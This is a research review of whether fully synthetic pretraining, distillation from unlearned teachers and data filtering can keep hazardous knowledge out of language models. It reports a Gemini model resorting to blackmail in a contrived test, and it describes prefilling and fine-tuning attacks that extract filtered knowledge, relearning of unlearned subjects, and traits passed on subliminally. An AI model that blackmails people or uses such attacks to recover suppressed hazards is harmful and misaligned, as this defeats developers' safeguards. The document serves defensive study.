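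*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings when the ordinary text is corrupted. When random tokens replaced 15% of the training sequences, a 1-billion-parameter model first trained on 65 million tokens from random neural networks matched the baseline's loss with 49% less ordinary text. The benefit grew with the amount of noise, so it would probably be smaller for a carefully curated corpus.

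### How far this is from a small curated corpus

Lee and colleagues hope to eventually pretrain entirely on clean synthetic data, then fine-tune on a small, curated collection of natural text to teach the model semantics. That is close to what the safety proposal needs. But in each of these studies, nearly all the training text is natural. The table lists five of them, with the largest model in each.

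| Study | Parameters | Procedural tokens | Natural tokens afterwards | Natural tokens per procedural token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million | 98 billion | about 600 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 82 million | about 4.4 billion | about 50 |
| Shinnick and colleagues | 360 million | about 1% of the total | 7.2 billion | about 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 2.5 billion | about 100 billion | about 40 |
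| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | about 1 billion | 75.5 billion | about 70 |

Reaching Lee and colleagues' goal would mean reversing this ratio, and adding more automaton tokens doesn't seem to be enough. With ten or more cell states, the benefit peaked at a moderate number of tokens and then levelled off. With two-state automata, it kept growing, which is more hopeful. Lee and colleagues say that whether automata can replace natural text remains an open question.

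One experiment by Stern and colleagues comes closer to the goal. They trained a 336-million-parameter model on just 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, and a procedural warm-up helped even with well-chosen starting weights. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. A team could realistically check a corpus of 100 million tokens, which is not much larger than SYNTH's seed collection. But the models trained on so little text were very weak. With 50 million tokens, a warm-up on brackets raised the score on a set of 22 benchmarks from 0.024 to 0.032, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

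Another result suggests that procedural data complements web text but can't replace it. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the second stage, leaving only code and mathematics, the benefit of the warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

### Sim-to-real transfer in robotics

Millidge borrowed the term "sim-to-real" from robotics, which has a longer record of training in simulation. A controller can be trained much faster in simulation than on a real robot, without breaking anything, but it may fail on the real machine because real friction, motor delays and camera images differ from the simulated ones. Engineers call this difference the reality gap.

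Domain randomisation is one way to make models trained in simulation work in the real world. The simulator changes properties such as friction, weight, lighting and surface texture from one trial to the next, so that the real world amounts to one more variation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Two years later, OpenAI trained a robot hand in a heavily randomised simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand could finish only about 20% of the hardest scrambles. Its controller had a memory, which let it adapt to the physics it encountered during a trial. Lee and colleagues' automata work on a similar principle, because each sequence follows a new rule and the model has to adapt to what came earlier in the sequence.

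Engineers can also fine-tune the controller on real data. In 2019, James and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up objects. It succeeded in 70% of attempts on unfamiliar real objects with no real practice, and in 91% after 5,000 real grasps. An earlier system had needed 580,000 real grasps to do about as well. Millidge hopes for the same kind of result from a large stage of training on artificial data followed by a small one on real data.

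Simulation was still central to robotics in 2025, but leading methods also relied on real data. Tairan He and colleagues trained humanoid robots in simulation and recorded how the real machines moved. They used the difference between simulated and real motion to correct the simulator, then trained the controllers further. For object-handling tasks, Maddukuri and colleagues trained on simulated and real examples together. Adding the simulated examples improved real-world performance by an average of 38%.

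### Where the analogy breaks down

A physics simulator works because engineers know the laws of motion. Many of its remaining errors concern quantities they can measure or randomise, such as friction. Nobody knows comparable laws for human language or society. The closest thing to a simulator of human writing is a language model trained on human writing, and it may contain knowledge of the subjects the developer wants to leave out. A cellular automaton avoids this problem only because it doesn't simulate anything people write about.

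Randomisation also works poorly for facts. A controller that has practised with many levels of friction can cope with a new one, but a model that reads a different capital of Mongolia in every document won't learn the real one. It may instead learn to look for the answer in the text it is given. This skill could be useful in a model that gets its facts from approved documents, but it would also help the model use a hazardous document.

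Real data also has to supply much more in language modelling than in robotics. In James and colleagues' experiment, the arm had already learned about shapes, gravity and the task in simulation, so 5,000 real grasps only had to correct the details. A model learns no words or facts from a procedural warm-up, so real text has to supply them all. The simulated worlds that Cannell and Millidge imagined would contain both, but somebody would have to write them, most likely with a language model. Deliberate falsehoods are not an easy substitute for missing facts either, since O'Brien and colleagues had little success training a model on false documents about hazardous biology.

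### What the final real-data phase would have to contain

After a purely procedural first stage, the final phase would have to teach the model to read, write and follow instructions. It would also have to supply general knowledge and whatever users need in fields such as medicine, chemistry and law. A developer could add a middle stage of generated text, as in SYNTH, and leave only styles and formats for the final phase. That would reduce the amount of real text, but it would also bring back a teacher model and all the knowledge it contains.

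A corpus small enough to read also mentions most of its facts too few times for a model to store them efficiently. The developer could repeat the corpus, but Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repetition fell quickly after about four passes. Rephrasing the text would add variety but would again require a language model.

Excluded subjects could reappear in the parts of this corpus that make the model useful. A medical text may explain how a pathogen spreads, and a chemistry text may describe a toxic by-product. Conversations with real users may include questions about weapons. Even the examples that teach a model to refuse contain dangerous requests, so the model learns which dangerous subjects exist and some of their vocabulary.

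The risk grows with the size of the corpus. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains material from the forget domain, a filter removes 99% of those documents, and each document is a thousand tokens long. A corpus of a billion tokens would then contain one hazardous document on average, and the 98 billion tokens in Lee and colleagues' largest experiment would contain about 100 such documents.

The model may also retain material introduced at this point better than material from earlier stages. Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose their ability to predict brackets, automata and even code as soon as training switched to web text. No later training would displace hazardous text introduced in the last phase.

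A warm-up that lets a model learn ordinary subjects from a third less text may also let it learn a hazardous subject from fewer stray documents, or from fewer documents that an attacker supplies later. A developer might therefore need a stricter filter for this final phase than for the same amount of text in ordinary pretraining.

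## What a student model inherits from the model that wrote its data

Because procedural data supplies no facts, a useful synthetic corpus will nearly always come from a teacher model that learned from the web. The text it generates may contain hazardous facts. Less obviously, text on unrelated subjects may carry traces of the teacher that a filter for forbidden subjects could not catch.

### Facts stated in the generated text

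If a fraction r of N generated documents state something hazardous and a detector misses a fraction m of those, N × r × m hazardous documents remain in the corpus. The table applies this formula to 160 million documents, about twice the number of rows in SYNTH. The leak rates (r) and miss rates (m) are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumed leak rate (r) | Hazardous documents generated | Left if the detector misses 10% | Left if it misses 1% |
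|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 160 | 16 | about 2 |

With a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would have to catch 99.994% of the hazardous documents to leave only one. A second detector that also misses 1% would cut the remaining 160 documents to about 2 if the two made unrelated mistakes, but detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same documents.

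Repeated leaks of one fact remain the most worrying kind. If the detector has a blind spot and all 160 remaining documents state the same fact, 14 passes over the corpus would expose the student to it over 2,000 times, which is more than enough to learn it.

A developer can estimate the leak rate by having experts check a random sample of documents. If the experts find nothing hazardous in n documents, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After a clean sample of 3,000, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 160,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of 160 million before filtering. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would require checking 3 million documents, which would take one expert about 25 working years at a minute per document.

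An overcautious detector is less of a problem with generated text than with web text, because the developer can replace the documents it wrongly flags. If the detector flags 1% of harmless documents, the developer loses 1.6 million of them and can generate replacements for about 1% of the original cost. But many of the flagged documents will cover subjects close to the forget domain, such as ordinary virology, and the detector will flag their replacements too.

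### Learning from a teacher that has unlearned

A developer could also lower the leak rate by removing the hazardous knowledge from the teacher before it generates any data. This unlearning is usually shallow, and a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. That is a serious fault in a model meant for release, but it may matter much less in a teacher, because the student receives the teacher's outputs and not its weights.

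Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small models they had trained themselves. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the forget domain. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and the four arithmetic operations, and multiplication and division were the forget domain. They also trained "oracle" models of the same sizes on data without the forget domain, to compare against what perfect filtering would produce.

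They began with the best outcome that unlearning could hope for. They trained the model that knew Korean to match the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, and did the same with a model that started from random weights. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at each position in the text is

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. In both cases it fell close to zero, so both students behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean.

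Lee, Foote and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the one that worked best for an attacker. The student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

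This is probably because training on outputs changes a network only as much as is needed to match them. The easiest way to stop a network from predicting Korean is to suppress its ability to do so while leaving that ability in place, and a little more training can undo the suppression. A network with random weights has no such ability to begin with, and nothing in the teacher's outputs would train it to develop one.

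The next experiment replaced the oracle with ordinary unlearned models, because a developer who had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything. One method, MaxEnt, trains a model to assign equal probability to every token when it processes text from the forget domain. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 that guessing uniformly over the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens would give, and barely changed the loss on English. In arithmetic, accuracy fell from 87% to about 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

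The researchers then trained randomly initialized students to match these unlearned teachers. The students relearned the forget domain much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations, left only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

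Half of the text in the Korean distillation was in Korean. The student processed all of it, but it was trained to match the teacher's nearly uniform probabilities rather than predict the next word in the text, so it could learn almost nothing about Korean. A developer using this method would therefore need to find only enough hazardous examples to make the teacher unlearn, rather than every hazardous document in the training data.

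### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, and N is random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual initialisation scale. With both set to 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. The damaged copy then learns to match the unlearned model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain domain or has been through the pretraining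 data once.

They scored robustness on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as filtering the data and retraining:

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forget domain after relearning. More damage increased robustness but required more training. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

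The labelling figure is more impressive than the compute figure. The compute figure compares UNDO with retraining and leaves out the compute for the original model, which a developer starting from nothing would also have to train. It also counts training steps, but each distillation step runs the teacher as well as updating the student. If the two models are the same size, running the teacher adds about a third to the compute per step, which could use up most of the saving.

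UNDO did less well on a realistic forget domain. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It slowed relearning in both subjects, but MMLU scores averaged 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They could use only α = 0.25, because at 0.6 the MMLU score fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and did not recover. They attribute this to too little training. Repairing this model used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had trained it on, whereas at α = 0.6 the Korean and arithmetic experiments needed about 35% and 20% of their original data, respectively. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with more compute.

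### From matched probabilities to generated text

These experiments are encouraging for fully synthetic pretraining. An important difference is that their students matched the teacher's probabilities for every token in existing text, whereas a student trained on a synthetic corpus gets only the token the teacher produced at each point.

In theory, training on a teacher's sampled text is closely related to training on its output probabilities. If the teacher samples a token v with probability p(v), the student's average loss on the sampled token is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Sampled text is therefore a noisier version of the same target, and a student needs more of it. But in a synthetic corpus the teacher also generates the surrounding text, so the student trains only on passages that the teacher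 produces. An unlearned teacher would rarely produce a passage about the forget domain, but if a seed or an odd prompt revived some suppressed knowledge, the resulting text would enter the corpus as ordinary training data.

Scale is another difference. The 100-million-parameter model was barely fluent, with a perplexity of about 140 on English text before any unlearning. Korean is also easy to separate from English, whereas hazardous virology shares its vocabulary, methods and textbooks with the rest of biology, so a teacher that has unlearned hazardous virology may generate poor text about other biology. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that would bear directly on the safety proposal, which is to train a large student from random weights on text sampled from an unlearned teacher and then measure how fast it relearns the removed knowledge.

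### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
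2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student fine-tunes on the remaining lists without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" far more often than before.

The effect depended on how the two models were related. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a love of owls passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation also relies on a shared starting point, which a simplified version of the argument makes clear. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs of teacher and student then differ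 by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between that movement and d is:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any text tends to pull the student in the direction of d, which includes whatever produces the love of cats. If the student starts from different weights, the same difference in outputs corresponds to some other change in the weights, and the argument no longer applies. Even when both models start from the same weights, the argument gives only a direction and doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular trait.

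Measurements inside the models are consistent with this account. *Subliminal learning is steering vector distillation*, by Blank and colleagues, proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activations that pushes it towards a particular behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared the shift in 30 students with the shift that the teacher's instruction causes in the base model. The average cosine between them was 0.63, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The students had moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

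### The dispute over fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources. It freezes each weight matrix of the original model and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Pretraining changes every weight and normally doesn't use LoRA, so a developer planning a synthetic corpus needs to know whether the effect also occurs without it.

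Nief and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the transfer of animal preferences from a teacher model to a student depended on the LoRA rank used to fine-tune the student. With Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights.

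The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt and in 13% when tested with an empty one, compared with a baseline of 9%. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to what the model computes at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

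Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replied in October with counterexamples in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer in Pythia-160M after updating all its weights with plain gradient descent, so transfer can't require LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The table compares students with control students, which trained on numbers from models without the preference. It shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much in those cases.

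| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after the student had trained on numbers for so long that its general language ability suffered.

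Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the transfer comes from how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only those frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo-1B, so the order and context of the numbers mattered more in OLMo-1B.

The negative result from Nief and colleagues may be partly due to their training settings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the best learning rate depends on the rank, and tunes it separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. Without such tuning, a researcher could miss a real effect because the learning rate was badly chosen. Nief and colleagues also used 10,000 examples per run, and a weak effect may need many more. Their title is too strong, but their evidence that the effect is fragile still holds.

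Preferences may also transfer less well through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that a preference transferred less well through answers to medical questions than through random numbers or gibberish. Students trained on the medical answers still showed the preference 34.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for a model without the bias.

A fully synthetic model is fairly safe here because, like the SYNTH models, it starts from random weights, usually has a different architecture from its teacher, and trains on sampled text. The Korean experiment also gives some indirect evidence. If the unlearned teacher's hidden Korean had passed through its probabilities to the students with fresh weights, they should have relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, but the best of them did not.

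### Skills, but so far no facts

A love of owls is a weak test of whether hazardous knowledge could spread this way, because the student already knows what owls are and only has to shift its preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a task the student could not already do. They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four numbers into four others, and fine-tuned the teacher, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 50,000 examples to predict the network's outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs (R² = 0.92).

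The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers removed every item that contained a digit or a word from the task, and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When the student was trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely tokens, it reached an R² of 0.38. A linear formula fitted to the real examples gets 0.27, so the student had learned some of the hidden network's nonlinear behavior. When the student was trained on the sampled words instead, its R² was 0.00, but it still learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time.

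A skill passed through sampled text more easily when the student already had a weak form of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when both models used LoRA adapters only in their attention layers. A control student fine-tuned on answers from the model without the letter-counting training scored 26.6%. A student from a different family, NVIDIA's Nemotron, did not improve, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

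Nobody appears to have shown factual knowledge passing through unrelated text. The random network comes closest, because the student could not have guessed it. But the network is a rule for turning numbers into other numbers, not a set of facts about the world. The transfer was also partial, required the teacher's probabilities, and was between copies of one model.

There is reason to expect facts to transfer poorly, since a technical procedure consists of many details that must all transfer intact, whereas a preference can be a single direction in a model's activations. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* found that a preference transfers almost fully when the student matches only about 500 dimensions of the teacher's internal state, so the signal carrying the preference is much smaller than the model.

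The amount of data is the main reason for caution. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students picked up the habit from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers, but needed 4.5 million lists to pick it up from sampled numbers. A pretraining corpus would be larger still, so a failure with 250,000 documents does not show what would happen with 160 million.

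Researchers could test directly, with little compute, whether a student learns facts that its training data never mentions. They could teach a model the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, have it generate text about other subjects, and remove every mention of the people. They could then train two students on that text, one starting from the teacher's base model and the other from random weights. If either student could pick out the people's birth cities more often than chance, facts would have passed through the filtered text.

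### Why deleting examples can fail

Filters can also fail to remove behaviour even when the data contains no hidden signal. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied this in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from example answers, which other models often generate. After this stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes denied that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

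To find the source, Engels and Nanda trained the pre-fine-tuning version of Flash on 10,000 prompts from another project, changing only which model wrote the answers. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and largely disappeared when other developers' models did. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

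In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the student's confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing Gemini's answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did little. After a deletion, Gemini's thousands of other answers still seem to convey the habit, perhaps through milder examples or a general impression of its character, whereas replacement answers show the student a different way to behave.

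Engels and Nanda count these results as evidence against subliminal learning because Flash and Pro started from different weights. Later results from Tang and colleagues weaken that inference, since different starting weights reduce transfer without ruling it out. The students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail, so direct inheritance probably doesn't fully explain their habits.

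Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning documents for their likely contribution to each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This rarely worked better than removing documents at random, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the documents did not stop the model from telling people their feelings were valid. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, which suggests the model had learned them before fine-tuning.

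Their filters did work when the unwanted material was new and confined to one source. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general. A language model judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the documents it flagged reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 19% to zero.

Hazardous facts are more like that planted advice than like a habit of mind. A student that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out, and it can't pick up a missing laboratory detail from the teacher's other answers, as it could a tone of voice, unless it can work the detail out. Even so, for subjects close to the forget domain, replacing text may be better than deleting it. A developer could have a teacher that has unlearned the hazardous material generate the virology and a stronger teacher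 generate everything else, which would keep some harmless virology in the corpus and reduce how many leaks a detector has to catch.

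## Inferring dangerous knowledge from safe data

Even if a developer catches every leak from the teacher, so that no document in the corpus states anything hazardous, a model may still be able to infer the missing knowledge from what the documents do state. For example, a description of a standard laboratory method may be harmless by itself but supply one step of a dangerous procedure. Language models can make inferences of this kind, although the ones researchers have demonstrated are much simpler than weapons work.

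### Working out a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents, without reasoning step by step when it answers. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model must combine many observations, and out-of-context because none of them appears in the prompt.

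In one experiment, researchers took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 25,225 statements about five unnamed cities. Each statement gave the distance or direction from a city with a label such as "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the unnamed city, but together the statements fixed its position. When asked which city the label stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the correct dish a probability of 57% even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

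The other four tasks had mixed results.

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of a biased coin | The size of the bias | Low accuracy, but the probabilities it gave separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | An input and output of one of 19 functions | The formula | Right for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
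| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on, so the ability may grow as models improve. But performance varied between runs and with the wording of the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models at the time were unlikely to do this in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex reasoning.

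The city task was also easier than inferring a hazard would be. The training data contained about 5,000 statements about each city, with no irrelevant text in between, and GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris, so it only had to match the label "City 50337" to it. A model without that earlier training could at best have inferred the city's coordinates. The functions task is a closer analogy, because the models built formulas such as x + 883 from familiar parts, and a dangerous procedure may also be a new combination of familiar steps.

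Later work has found more kinds of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term for any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the text the model is reading. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then report that they were risk-takers. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, 90 biographical details, each harmless on its own, led a model to adopt the identity they jointly fit. A filter that judges documents one at a time would miss such a combination.

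Models still make these inferences unreliably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. When they gave it sample replies, it could name the chatbot that always answers in German, but it struggled to name the one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers or the one that favours words beginning with vowels.

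Some of the inferences are also false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and concluded that hallucinations and correct inferences from new facts come from the same mechanism, a tendency to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. A model that fills gaps in its knowledge of a forbidden subject would therefore probably get some of them wrong, and a user who doesn't know the subject would find it hard to tell which.

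### A world of invented drugs

The models in these experiments had all learned from the web before they were fine-tuned. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from random weights on text that a program generated from a table of invented facts. Their environment, MedSafetyWorld, is a toy case of fully synthetic pretraining in which they know exactly what each model was trained on.

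The table has 10,000 compounds with made-up names such as "glynervoxil" and 1,500 outcomes, each labelled safe or unsafe. The program randomly generates 20,000 links from single compounds to outcomes and 6,000 from pairs of compounds to outcomes. It states each link in up to 1,400 ways. The statements fall into four categories, shown here with simplified examples.

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
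|---|---|---|
| From compound to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From outcome to compound | To lower blood pressure, drug A works | Heart failure can come from drug B |

Only the bottom-right category counts as harmful, because it answers someone looking for a way to injure another person. The statement that drug B causes heart failure contains the same fact as the harmful statement, but it counts as benign because patients and doctors need to know about side effects.

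Li, Tang and colleagues trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens each, under different policies for handling the harmful statements. They then trained every model to refuse harmful requests, and all of them refused direct ones. Next they tried a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first word of the answer so that the model continues it instead of refusing, and a benign fine-tuning attack, in which further training on harmless examples weakens the refusals. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct compound.

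| Policy | Success of prefilling | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite harmful statements to describe the outcome as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Remove every statement about an unsafe outcome | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Remove harmful statements and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

With only the harmful statements removed, the models still answered correctly in about a third of attacks. A random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time, since on average about 13 of the 10,000 compounds cause any given outcome on their own.

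Rewriting did even worse than removal, probably because a rewritten statement still links the compound to its outcome, whatever it adds about danger. Clarke's proposal to rewrite doubtful documents may share this problem. Rewriting might remove a deceptive tone, but a faithful rewrite would keep any hazardous meaning.

Removing every mention of unsafe outcomes stopped the attacks but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li, Tang and colleagues say the policy left the model with too little data to answer these questions well. However, the test includes questions about side effects, and the policy had deleted the answers to them. Those deletions could account for the whole drop. If the three categories of safe question count equally and the model was equally good at each, losing one entirely would cut the score from 73.5% to 49.0%. The loss still matters to anyone who needs to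 know about side effects, but the result doesn't show that removing data this broadly damages a model's knowledge of other subjects.

### Training a model to check its own output

The last policy in the table is Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li, Tang and colleagues propose as an alternative to relying on clean data alone. A program splits each training document into short segments, and a small classifier model labels each one safe or unsafe. After each segment, the program inserts a brief note with the label and, for unsafe segments, the kind of danger. It then adds an end-of-text marker if the segment is unsafe. This trains the model to classify what it has just produced and to stop if it is unsafe. Later fine-tuning uses the same format.

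In MedSafetyWorld, this reduced the success of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on benign questions was 75.0%. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered educational web text, prefilling attacks produced unsafe answers 64% of the time without reflections and 7.5% with them. Adding reflections only during fine-tuning resulted in an 18% rate, and adding them only during pretraining did not help.

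Reflections teach the model a habit of stopping but leave the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so they are closer to refusal training than to keeping the knowledge out. The habit is also easy to remove from an open-weight model. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 79.5%. The rate rose to only 7.0% when the developer could mix a few safety examples into the attacker's data and add a marker that prompts the model to reflect. The method is therefore promising for a company that controls how people fine-tune and use its model, but it can't replace keeping the knowledge out of a model that anyone can download.

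### Why the attacks on the filtered model worked

To give the harmful answer in MedSafetyWorld, a model must reverse a stated fact, which language models usually do badly. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a test is fair only if the reversal follows from the original fact. MedSafetyWorld meets this condition, since a drug that causes heart failure is a possible cause of heart failure.

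The filtered model's training data probably helped it infer compounds from their outcomes. The corpus still contained statements that went from a safe outcome to the compound that causes it, and the model could learn the reversal from these. It also contained sentences that mention a compound and its outcome together without saying that one causes the other. If some of these name a dangerous outcome before its compound, the model had already been trained on that pair in reverse order.

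The 43.2% success rate after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because Li, Tang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data in two different ways. In one place they say the safe examples go from outcome to compound, and in another they say the examples go from pairs of compounds to outcomes. Training on examples that go from outcome to compound would have given the model direct practice at reversing facts.

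Removing all the reversed statements, including the safe ones, and repeating the attacks would show how much those statements matter. If the attacks then failed, a developer generating a corpus could try stating sensitive facts in one direction only. But an attacker could get around that without a jailbreak by asking the harmless question "what does this drug do?" about each of the 10,000 compounds and sorting the answers by outcome. This would work as long as the model answers questions about side effects.

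### Longer chains of inference

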